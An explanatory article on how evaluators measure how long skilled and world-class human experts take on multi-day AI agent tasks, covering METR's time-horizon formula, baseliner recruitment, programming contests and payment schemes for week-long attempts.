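# Measuring How Long World-Class Experts Take on Multi-Day AI Agent Tasks

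## What a human expert baseline is and why long tasks need one

A human expert baseline is a record of how skilled people perform on a task that evaluators also give to an AI system. It gives evaluators something to compare the AI's result with. If an AI makes a program run 22 times faster, they can't tell from that number alone whether a good engineer would have achieved the same speedup in a morning or not at all. Evaluators can get a baseline for an hour-long task at little cost by paying a few professionals to try it. Baselines for week-long tasks are slow and expensive to produce, and most of the longest tasks now in use don't have one.

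### Agents, tasks and baseliners

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps by running commands, editing files, reading the results and trying again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this software the harness and uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting. Evaluators usually count the model and harness together, which makes the comparison with a person fairer, since people also use tools.

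An agent task is a self-contained piece of work with instructions, a computing environment and a scoring rule. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In one, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from sample files. The human time for this task is 56 minutes. In another, rated at eight hours, the agent has to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any functions. Kwa and most of the co-authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and has produced much of the evidence on long tasks.

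A long task has to be more than a collection of short, independent ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

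Baseliners are the people evaluators pay to attempt these tasks. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. In a fixed-time design, every baseliner gets the same number of hours, and evaluators measure the score each one reaches. In a fixed-target design, evaluators set the same success threshold (the score that counts as a success) for every baseliner and measure how long each one takes to reach it.

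Kwa and colleagues combined both kinds of data. Their largest source of long tasks, a collection called HCAST, sets a target score, and the baseliners' times measure how long they took to reach it. RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems in machine learning, gives people a fixed amount of time, so every task in it is rated at eight hours. An agent succeeds on a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

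### What "the agent can do 40-hour tasks" rests on

The forty hours in this claim are the time a human would need for the work, not the time the AI spends running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR does not report their running times. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

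To arrive at such a figure, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, assigned each a human time, and ran each agent about eight times on every task. They then fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the predicted probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task, and t is the task length, a single number for how long the task takes a human. Where baseliners had attempted the task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the nth root of the product of n times, so 4 hours and 16 hours average to 8. The agent's time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, x is zero, and the predicted success rate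 is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. The fitting procedure treats t as fixed and estimates h and β from the agent's record.

To see what follows if t is wrong, suppose an agent attempts three tasks many times each. Baseliners needed 5, 10 and 20 hours, and the agent succeeds in two thirds, one half and one third of its attempts, respectively. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t), and h = 10 hours fits all three results exactly (10/15, 10/20 and 10/30).

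Now suppose the baseliners were competent but slow, and a world-class expert would have needed half as long on every task, or 2.5, 5 and 10 hours. The agent's results don't change, but the task it solves 50% of the time is now a 5-hour task, so its horizon h is 5 hours. Multiplying all the human times by a constant multiplies h by the same constant.

An error in the longest task's time alone can make an agent look less capable by one measure and more capable by another. Suppose the first two times stay at 5 and 10 hours, but the correct time for the third is 40 hours instead of 20. Refitting the curve with equal weight on each task gives a β of about 0.64 and a 50% horizon, h, of about 12.5 hours, which is a quarter longer than before. The curve is also flatter, so the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed four times in five, drops from 2.5 hours to about 1.4.

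Errors of this size are realistic. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, meaning how long it takes the best agents' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The invented case suggests why. If all human times are off by the same factor, so are all agents' horizons, and the ratio between an old agent's horizon and a new one's doesn't change. A weak baseline can therefore still support a claim about the pace of progress, but a claim about a specific number of hours needs a good one. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, which could distort even the trend because the error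 would then vary with task length.

Even when the human times are right, the formula relies on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes. A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a single task can be far from 50%. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

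### The call for world-class, multi-day tasks

METR's baseliners are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Few people would call them world-class. The demand for a higher standard of expertise came largely from people who worry about catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, set out that demand in a 2025 call for proposals.

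The funder, Coefficient Giving, started from a kind of safety policy called an if-then commitment. An AI developer promises that if its system reaches a certain capability, it will take a certain step, such as pausing training until better safeguards exist. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a promise, but its value depends on the quality of the test that triggers it. Coefficient Giving judged the existing tests inadequate for this. Many could help rule out a danger when a model failed them, but the funder also wanted a high score to be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

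That aim explains both parts of the phrase "world-class, multi-day". The funder's list of capabilities included automating many or all of the tasks that top AI researchers and engineers now do. A test based on average engineers would not show whether an agent had reached that level. Length mattered because easier tests were becoming less useful as models improved. Leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it first appeared, but OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% by the time of the call. Coefficient Giving therefore expected a sufficiently difficult benchmark to need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

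The same document left open how to tell whether a task met this description, listing how to set a clear, measurable threshold for world-class human performance as an unanswered research question. It made difficulty a necessary criterion for funding but listed comparison baselines as a "nice-to-have" feature. It described the appropriate baseline as depending on the threat under study, and recommended that in many cases it cover both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, incentives, time and training. A benchmark could therefore meet the funder's formal requirements because its designers believed the work would take an expert days, even if no expert had done it.

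### How far agents have come

In 2025 that was mostly a problem for the future, since the best agents still failed at most tasks longer than a few hours. The estimates below show how quickly this changed. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of its test suite. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March.

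| Agent's model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen faster than the horizons grow. The upper end is less than three times the lower for o3 and more than twelve times the lower for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite contained few very long tasks, the newest models already solved most of its tasks, and the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. In the January revision, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In May, it added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it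 then had.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reported new evaluations of public models. The suite now included tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original. Leading agents, including those built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information for that figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

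The working-week figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tried agents on work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which METR has to produce without timing people from start to finish. The headline figure for the most capable agents therefore depends on the least tested input to the formula. If the estimates are all twice as high as they should be, a headline figure of one five-day working week should be two and a half days.

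Agents are improving so quickly that evaluators will find it hard to catch up. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend they saw in 2025 and expected agents to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubles every 3.6 months from one week, agents would reach one month in the middle of 2027. An evaluator who spends half a year recruiting experts and timing them on week-long tasks could finish with tasks that are already too short to measure the newest agents.

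### Why the measurements are hard to get

World-class experts are few by definition, and long tasks take a lot of their time. The human data behind the 2025 time-horizon paper covers 2,529 hours across more than 800 attempts, or about three hours each. Ten forty-hour tasks, each attempted by three experts, would take 1,200 hours, nearly half that total, but yield only thirty attempts.

Experts work at very different speeds, so thirty attempts may be too few. In one small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The maintainers already knew the project, so the two groups weren't equally placed, but the result suggests how much a task's measured length can depend on who does it. With three people per task, one unusually fast or slow person can shift the average considerably.

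Some experts do not finish. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. A geometric mean of successful times leaves out the other attempts, although an attempt abandoned after ten hours is also evidence of how long the task takes. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts in the calculation, the agents' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

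## Finding and choosing the experts

"Expert" can mean several kinds of people, who may take very different amounts of time on the same task. Evaluators have to decide whose time they want to measure before they look for anyone to hire.

### What "expert" can mean

In the eight-hour task described earlier, someone speeds up a trading-strategy tool with custom graphics-chip code. A competent programmer who has rarely written such code could do it after some reading. Timing that programmer shows whether an agent can replace someone a company might hire for the job. METR recommends reading a two-hour task in its own figures as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

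A specialist who writes graphics-chip code every week can skip the reading a generalist would have to do. Suppose the specialist needs one hour and the generalist eight. An agent that succeeds may know what the specialist knows and have done only an hour's worth of work. The specialist's time is therefore the better guide to how much sustained work an agent can do, as opposed to how much it knows. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, says METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. This is hard in practice. In one METR task, the baseliner has to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting files. Rein says this task relies somewhat more on expertise, such as knowing which published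 attacks to adapt, than on a long series of actions.

Timing the best people in a field shows whether AI can match those who determine how fast the field advances. This comparison is relevant to Coefficient Giving's concern about AI automating the work of top AI researchers. Timing METR's baseliners doesn't provide it because, as METR acknowledges, top engineers such as those at AI labs would be faster.

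An insider, such as the engineer who maintains the trading tool, already knows where it is slow and which fixes have failed before. The insider's time can be used to judge whether the tool's owner would gain by giving the work to an agent. As Kwa and colleagues point out, the owner gains only if paying for the agent and for checking its work costs less than having the maintainer do it.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, but being world-class doesn't make up for being new to a project. A junior maintainer may well finish a small repair faster than a famous engineer who has never seen the code.

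### The people METR has timed

METR found most of its HCAST baseliners through its employees' professional contacts. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the time-horizon work, cites the HCAST paper as reporting that 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from a top-100 university. METR drew on the same pool for RE-Bench, according to Kwa and colleagues. It let the RE-Bench baseliners use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

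Witkin objects that a few people per task, all from one social network, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans". That is correct about sampling, but a random sample of engineers wouldn't serve METR's purpose either. Rein explains in AXRP's interview that METR wants people who would naturally do such tasks in their work and have a reasonable amount of expertise in the area. The more serious problem is that nobody knows where METR's pool falls between the average engineer and the best.

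Kwa and colleagues say their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. But the baseliners know much less about each task than an employee would, which lengthens them. METR now expects this lack of context to have the larger effect, making its times longer than those of professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. Some baseliners also worked outside their specialities. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR staff found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port.

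### Contractors against maintainers

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of context directly in the small experiment on METR's own software. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from the code METR uses to analyse its results. The code's maintainers had resolved these issues during their normal work and recorded how long they took. METR then gave issues to outside baseliners and to agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

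Unlike most of METR's tasks, these had no automatic scoring. Maintainers graded each solution by hand, as they would a colleague's proposed change. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. One issue contained two separate jobs, so the results cover six pieces of work.

| Piece of work | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Baseliner's score | Ratio | Difference |
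|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | none | none | none | none |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | none | none | none |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long is therefore based on four comparisons. In one (Issue 8), the baseliner's solution was not yet good enough to accept, so an acceptable one would have taken longer. In another (the second job in Issue 9), the baseliner worked on a slightly different version of the task.

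The ratios vary a great deal, but in all four cases the baseliner needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, or about 80 on average. This pattern fits newcomers needing a fixed amount of time to find their way around unfamiliar code at least as well as it fits them working more slowly throughout. On a task that takes a maintainer 40 hours, a newcomer who needs a fixed 80 extra minutes would take a little over 41 hours, while one who is 5.5 times slower throughout would take 220.

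A second check by Kwa and colleagues suggests that the time lost to unfamiliar code matters less as tasks get longer. They gave baseliners six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on the two tasks estimated at one to four hours.

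Neither check covers tasks that take days. The only task that took a METR maintainer several hours has no baseliner time, and a newcomer probably has to learn much more of the codebase for a large job than for a five-minute repair. New junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much at a company. The multiplier of 5 to 18 is good evidence that context matters for small repairs, but evaluators shouldn't apply it to a 40-hour task.

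The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Issue 11, for example, required adding simple comments to ten files. Maintainers did it in under five minutes, yet no agent completed it in about 30 tries. The contractors and the agents seemed to struggle for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one question, about a standard statistical method, was "what is bootstrapping again?" The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Still, the closer match suggests that a contractor's time may better predict whether an agent will succeed, even though a maintainer's time is a better guide to how much the success is worth.

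The choice of expert also affects the grading. When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. A long task without automatic scoring may need insiders to grade it even if outsiders do the work.

### Selecting for skill

Evaluators can check a degree or a list of past employers in minutes, but neither shows that someone can stay with a hard problem for several days. Referrals can, because former colleagues have seen how the person handles a long project. However, relying on referrals limits the pool to the evaluators' own circle, which Witkin criticises.

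A work sample comes closer to what evaluators want to measure. In *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice posted on Effective Altruism New Zealand's website, METR said it would judge applicants on a paid sample task and did not require formal credentials. It expected the sample to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. A long sample tests both skill and willingness to work under METR's conditions. It doesn't test how someone performs over a week, though, and a person can do well for one day and then lose track of the work, or pursue a bad plan for three days before noticing.

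No published comparison appears to show which of these methods best predicts performance over several days. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the baseliners whose abilities METR's staff were very confident in, and the overall trend was largely the same. This makes the trend more credible, but it doesn't show whether the staff's confidence was justified. To test a selection method, evaluators would need to compare applicants' results on the sample with their later results on long tasks, and they would need to include some applicants who did poorly on the sample. Few evaluators will want to pay those applicants to attempt tasks that take an expert a week.

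Recruiting is also harder now because many good programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR allowed its HCAST baseliners to use the internet but not language models. In February, METR (2026) described the effects of a similar restriction in another study, which measured how much AI tools speed up open-source developers' work. The 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

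More developers than before refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. But it thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

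Evaluators most need human times for tasks like that developer's example. If the people who benefit most from AI decline to spend a week without it, the remaining volunteers will be unrepresentative. Some may also be slower than they would have been in 2023 because they have lost practice. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments and possibly higher pay, but evaluators can't shorten a task when its length is what they want to measure.

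### Contests as a source of world-class attempts

Programming contests get attempts from some of the best programmers in the world without anyone having to hire them. Entrants have already shown their skill in earlier contests, and they have a strong reason to try hard.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held each year in Tokyo, have a heuristic division in which finalists compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. OpenAI entered a model in the 2025 final, which lasted ten hours. The model ran on its own throughout, under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model,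 a margin of about 9.5%.

Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system easily won the 2026 heuristic final, which now ran over two days and used a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak, one of the few people qualified to estimate how long experts would take, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Nobody tested the guess by continuing to work on the problem under contest conditions.

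A contest fixes many conditions that evaluators would otherwise have to arrange themselves, such as giving everyone the same problem and deadline. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants in that final worked alone, had to wait five minutes between submissions, and received their final scores on test inputs that the organisers had not used during the contest. The last rule makes it harder to win by tuning a program to known tests.

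But the result is a score at a deadline, which evaluators can't easily convert into a completion time. Dębiak's 9.5% lead in 2025 could represent ten minutes of work or five hours. Submission times could help, since an evaluator could choose a score and look up when each finalist first reached it. But if the evaluator used the AI's final score as the success threshold, only one person would have a time from 2025, and nobody would have one from 2026.

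The same issue arose in a simpler form in the 2026 algorithm division, which gave competitors seven hours to solve five problems with exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five, including two that no human solved. The 12 human competitors were among the world's best, but their results show only that each of those two problems takes such people longer than the time they had.

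Even the hours worked are uncertain in a contest that lasts more than a day. AtCoder closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 during the 2026 heuristic final, but the closure doesn't show how long each finalist slept or thought about the problem overnight. The same work might also take fewer working hours in an ordinary week, when the expert is less tired. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes Dębiak as exhausted after several competitions in three days with hardly any sleep.

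Contest problems also cover only a narrow part of technical work. A finalist starts with a clear problem statement and an exact scoring rule, and doesn't have to understand a large existing codebase or work out what the customer wanted. Contests come closest to testing the specialist in a technique, with as little context as possible. They can show that AI has passed the best people at that kind of work, but they are little evidence of how long a top engineer would take to rebuild a company's payment system.

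Online contests offer many more attempts, though the average contestant is less skilled. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent came 21st among about 1,000 human participants in a live AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025. Sakana AI says the agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants in a later one. Benchmark designers can also reuse old results. *LiveOIBench* compares models with the real scores of contestants in informatics olympiads, which are programming contests for top students. With so many contestants, evaluators can see how human performance is distributed, which they can't do with three hired baseliners.

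### Are the right people available at all?

Some critics think METR's pool is unsuitable for long tasks however carefully METR screens it. They argue that people who can do a hard 16-hour task well already have demanding jobs, at AI labs or trading firms for example, and don't take freelance work. Those who do take it may lack the skill for the task, and their times would then show how long a struggling person takes.

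Some evidence supports this view. METR's recruitment notice offered $100 an hour plus bonuses, while Kwa and colleagues value the time of an engineer at Google's L4 grade at about $144 an hour. Baseliners often succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for AI agents and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task.

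Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. The payment scheme gave people a reason to give up early on a doubtful task and move to one with better expected earnings, and some stopped for no clear reason on tasks that seemed within their abilities. We therefore can't judge from this figure whether the pool was capable of long work.

A better reply is that METR's main conclusion is about the rate of progress, which depends much less on the quality of the pool. METR argues that because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. As a rough check, suppose the best specialists would need only a fifth of the recorded time on the longest tasks and the full recorded time on the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. The range of task lengths would shrink from a factor of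 10,000 to 2,000, or from 13.3 doublings to 11, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight and a half.

The reply is much weaker for recent progress. Suppose the recorded horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, and the whole fivefold error builds up over that stretch. The best specialists would need 1 hour and 3.2 hours for the same tasks, so the horizon measured against them would double only 1.7 times. A doubling time of four months would become nine and a half months. Witkin argues more generally that very short tasks can't get much shorter, but long ones might when the right specialist does them. METR partly agrees, accepting that a systematic error in the lengths of its longer tasks, most of which nobody has timed, could distort its view of how much progress sped up in 2025.

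The objection holds for a claim that an agent can do several days of a world-class expert's work, because a stable trend can't make up for a pool without such experts. But evaluators can sometimes time such experts. AtCoder's finalists gave up two days for a first prize of one million yen and the chance to beat an AI. METR's maintainers supplied times without becoming contractors, because METR recorded work they had to do anyway. An AI lab could do the same with its best engineers on week-long projects, although each project would usually produce a completion time for only one person.

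### When stronger people get the harder tasks

Giving easy tasks to ordinary professionals and keeping the best people for the hardest ones is a sensible way to save money, but it distorts the time scale. Suppose an ordinary professional would need 4 hours for one task and 32 for another. If the evaluator gives the first task to that professional and the second to someone who works four times as fast, the measured times are 4 and 8 hours. The second task then looks twice as long as the first, although it would take any one person eight times as long.

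If an agent's horizon moves from the first task to the second in a year, it has doubled three times when measured against ordinary professionals, or once every four months. On the evaluator's scale it has doubled only once, so the agent's progress looks three times slower than it was, and its final horizon looks like 8 hours instead of 32. Witkin describes the opposite distortion, in which the people who do the long tasks lack the right speciality, making those tasks look too long. Kwa and colleagues tried to match people with suitable tasks but expect that the matches were imperfect, so their data may contain both errors.

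The same thing can happen even if evaluators don't assign people this way, because hard tasks filter out weaker people when only successful attempts count. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple kind of differential equation. Each might take a couple of minutes for people who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. METR wants to leave out this kind of difficulty, which works if people with the right expertise do every task, but not if generalists set the times for short tasks and specialists set them for long ones.

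To correct for the difference, evaluators can estimate people's speed and the tasks' length together:

log T = d − s + e

Here T is the time one person takes on one task, d is the task's length on a logarithmic scale, s is the person's speed on the same scale, and e covers everything else, including luck. The method works only if some people do both short and long tasks. If one group does all the short tasks and another does all the long ones, nobody can tell whether the long tasks are shorter than expected or the people doing them are faster, because adding the same amount to d for every long task and to s for everyone in the second group leaves the predicted times unchanged.

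To create the necessary overlap, evaluators can ask an expert who spends 40 hours on a long task to also do three one-hour tasks that ordinary professionals have already done. This adds less than a tenth to the expert's hours. If the expert finishes the short tasks in half the usual time, the evaluator has some reason to estimate that the long task would take an ordinary professional 80 hours. This estimate assumes that the expert's advantage is the same on week-long tasks as on one-hour tasks. The advantage may well be larger on long tasks, where an early choice between two approaches can save or waste several days.

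## Paying for and running attempts that last days

Evaluators have to decide how to pay the expert, which hours to count and whether the expert may use AI. Each choice can change the measured time, even for the same expert and task. For example, a bonus for speed may lead an expert to abandon a task they could have finished.

### One attempt, from trial to accepted record

Most attempts on HCAST, METR's main collection of longer tasks, lasted less than a day, but a week-long attempt would go through the same stages. Before paying outsiders, evaluators need to know that somebody can do the task with the instructions as written. A trial run can expose a missing file or an ambiguous sentence before it spoils several paid attempts. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task in their suite at least once. METR's own staff made many of these trial runs, and others took place under different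 conditions, so the times don't count as baselines.

The baseliner then receives the instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, along with any code, data and documentation the task needs. In the recordings METR staff watched, people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead matters little on long tasks, since even a full hour would be 2.5% of a 40-hour attempt.

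Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agents, using Vivaria, METR's open-source software for running agent evaluations. Baseliners and agents can have different interfaces as long as they can do the same things. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents at running an online shop, gave people the same software operations as the agents through pages and forms in a browser, with the same usage limits. On long machine learning tasks, the evaluator also has to match the hardware. If the agent can use eight GPUs and the expert has one, the expert may spend days waiting for results that the agent gets overnight.

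METR records the baseliner's screen and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. Its usual setup adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each measured time, which makes no difference for a task that takes two days. METR built a separate web application for its shortest tasks because the added time would ruin the measurement of a two-second task.

The attempt ends when the baseliner submits an answer, which a program scores between 0 and 1. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of baselines, but submitting too early is an exception. A careful baseliner therefore spends time checking the work first, and the measurement should include this time because an agent also has to judge when it has finished.

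METR then discards attempts with problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks in the time-horizon paper, 286 succeeded and passed this screening. (The total of 558 given earlier also includes RE-Bench.) METR therefore needed about eight attempts for every five it could use to calculate task lengths.

Evaluators should write down their rules for accepting attempts before the first attempt begins, because small changes to those rules can affect the results. In *StoreBench*, 36 attempts reached a final score, and the published human average of 0.708 uses 33 of them, one for each combination of test conditions. Using the earliest completed attempt for each combination would have given 0.656, so the choice of which three attempts to leave out raised the average by about 8%.

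Readers also need to know the conditions participants worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks anyone who publishes a human baseline to state at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use. To get full credit, publishers must also explain how they motivated participants to do well.

### What each way of paying rewards

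Hourly pay lets an expert accept a task of unknown length without risk. But it gives the expert no reason to hurry, and they can earn more by working slowly or overstating their hours. A recording can confirm that a person sat at the keyboard for 40 hours, but not whether a more motivated person would have needed only 30.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a case where this incentive could have affected a task's official length. The contributor designed one task and had to recruit and manage the person who tested it. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner succeeded at the task, so the tester's reported hours became METR's main evidence for how long it takes. The contributor vouches for their own honesty and the tester's, but was still uneasy about the arrangement.

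For its HCAST baselines, METR paid people for up to eight hours per task and added bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. A success bonus gives people a reason to care about the result, but it can also make quitting profitable. Suppose every success earns $400 (an invented figure) on top of the hourly wage. If a stuck baseliner thinks eight more hours of work would give them a 30% chance of finishing, their expected bonus for staying is $120, or $15 an hour. For a new two-hour task with an 80% chance of success, the expected bonus is $320, or $160 an hour. Both tasks pay the same wage, so a baseliner who wants to earn as much as possible will quit the first one.

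METR's scheme encouraged the early quitting described in the previous section in much this way, and also gave people a reason to submit a quick guess. Early quitting and quick guesses both reduce the number of successful attempts on hard tasks. The slowest people are probably the most likely to give up, which makes those tasks look shorter than they are.

Evaluators can reduce the temptation to leave by making the bonus grow with the length of the task. Suppose the bonus is $100 for each hour the task should take, and the stuck baseliner is working on a 16-hour task. Staying is now worth $60 an hour in expected bonus and leaving $80, so the difference is much smaller. Evaluators would have to estimate the task's length before measuring it, but a rough figure from the trial run would probably be enough.

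A bonus for beating other people creates urgency only among those who think they can win. On a week-long task with four experts, someone who loses a day to a bad idea may conclude early in the week that they can no longer win the bonus. The bonus also depends on who else took the task, so an excellent engineer may earn nothing extra because an exceptional one was in the same group. Because every hour counts against them, people also have a reason to skip their final checks or to do some of the work without recording the time.

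A flat fee per task rewards speed without ranking people. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for assessing the biosecurity risks of AI agents, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished and allowed up to five hours. Finishing in one hour instead of five raised a biologist's hourly pay from $40 to $200.

With a fixed fee, the expert's hourly pay falls if a task takes longer than expected. This risk is modest for a five-hour task but serious for one that lasts a week. If an evaluator offers $6,000 for a task that should take 40 hours, and it takes 80, the expert earns $75 an hour instead of $150. Experts who have other offers may leave halfway through, and those who foresee the problem will ask for more money or decline. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as finished. If any plausible submission earns the fee, people can hand in poor work, but if only success earns it,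 someone could work for two weeks and get nothing.

For an attempt that lasts several days, the best arrangement is probably hourly pay up to a generous limit, plus a completion bonus large enough to keep someone going after a bad day. The evaluator should also offer the expert no other tasks until the attempt is over, because the option of switching to another task made quitting profitable in the example above. Evaluators don't seem to have compared payment schemes experimentally on tasks this long, so this recommendation relies on reasoning about incentives.

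### When an attempt takes a week

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, explains that most of the tasks used to measure its original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Someone can finish an eight-hour attempt in a day, but a 40-hour attempt is interrupted by nights and often by a weekend or other work.

The simplest way to time an attempt is to measure from start to finish. After its pilot phase, *StoreBench* gave each person 12 hours from the moment they started, and the median attempt took 5.1 hours, including breaks. Over a week, this method mostly counts time away from work. An expert who works nine to five without breaks, Monday to Friday, works for 40 hours, but 104 hours pass from start to finish. The 40 active hours are the better measure of task length because they show how much labour the task needed.

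The evaluator still has to define an active hour. Suppose an expert starts a ten-hour training run each evening from Monday to Thursday and reads the results the next morning. The runs take 40 hours in total, but none of that counts as active time because the expert is at home. Another expert who starts the same runs in the morning and waits for them at the desk could record 80 hours for the same work, 40 of them spent waiting. The evaluator should specify whether waiting counts, and record calendar time and computer time alongside active hours.

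People also keep thinking about a hard problem after they stop work for the day, and some wake up with the answer. No recording can capture this, so the measured time will be too short by an unknown amount, probably most so on tasks that depend on a single good idea. Evaluators have more control over deliberate work outside agreed sessions. They can close the computing environment between sessions, much as AtCoder closed submissions overnight, and ask the expert each morning what they read or worked out since the day before. Experts have a reason to hide this work if they are hoping for a speed bonus, but not if they are paid by the hour.

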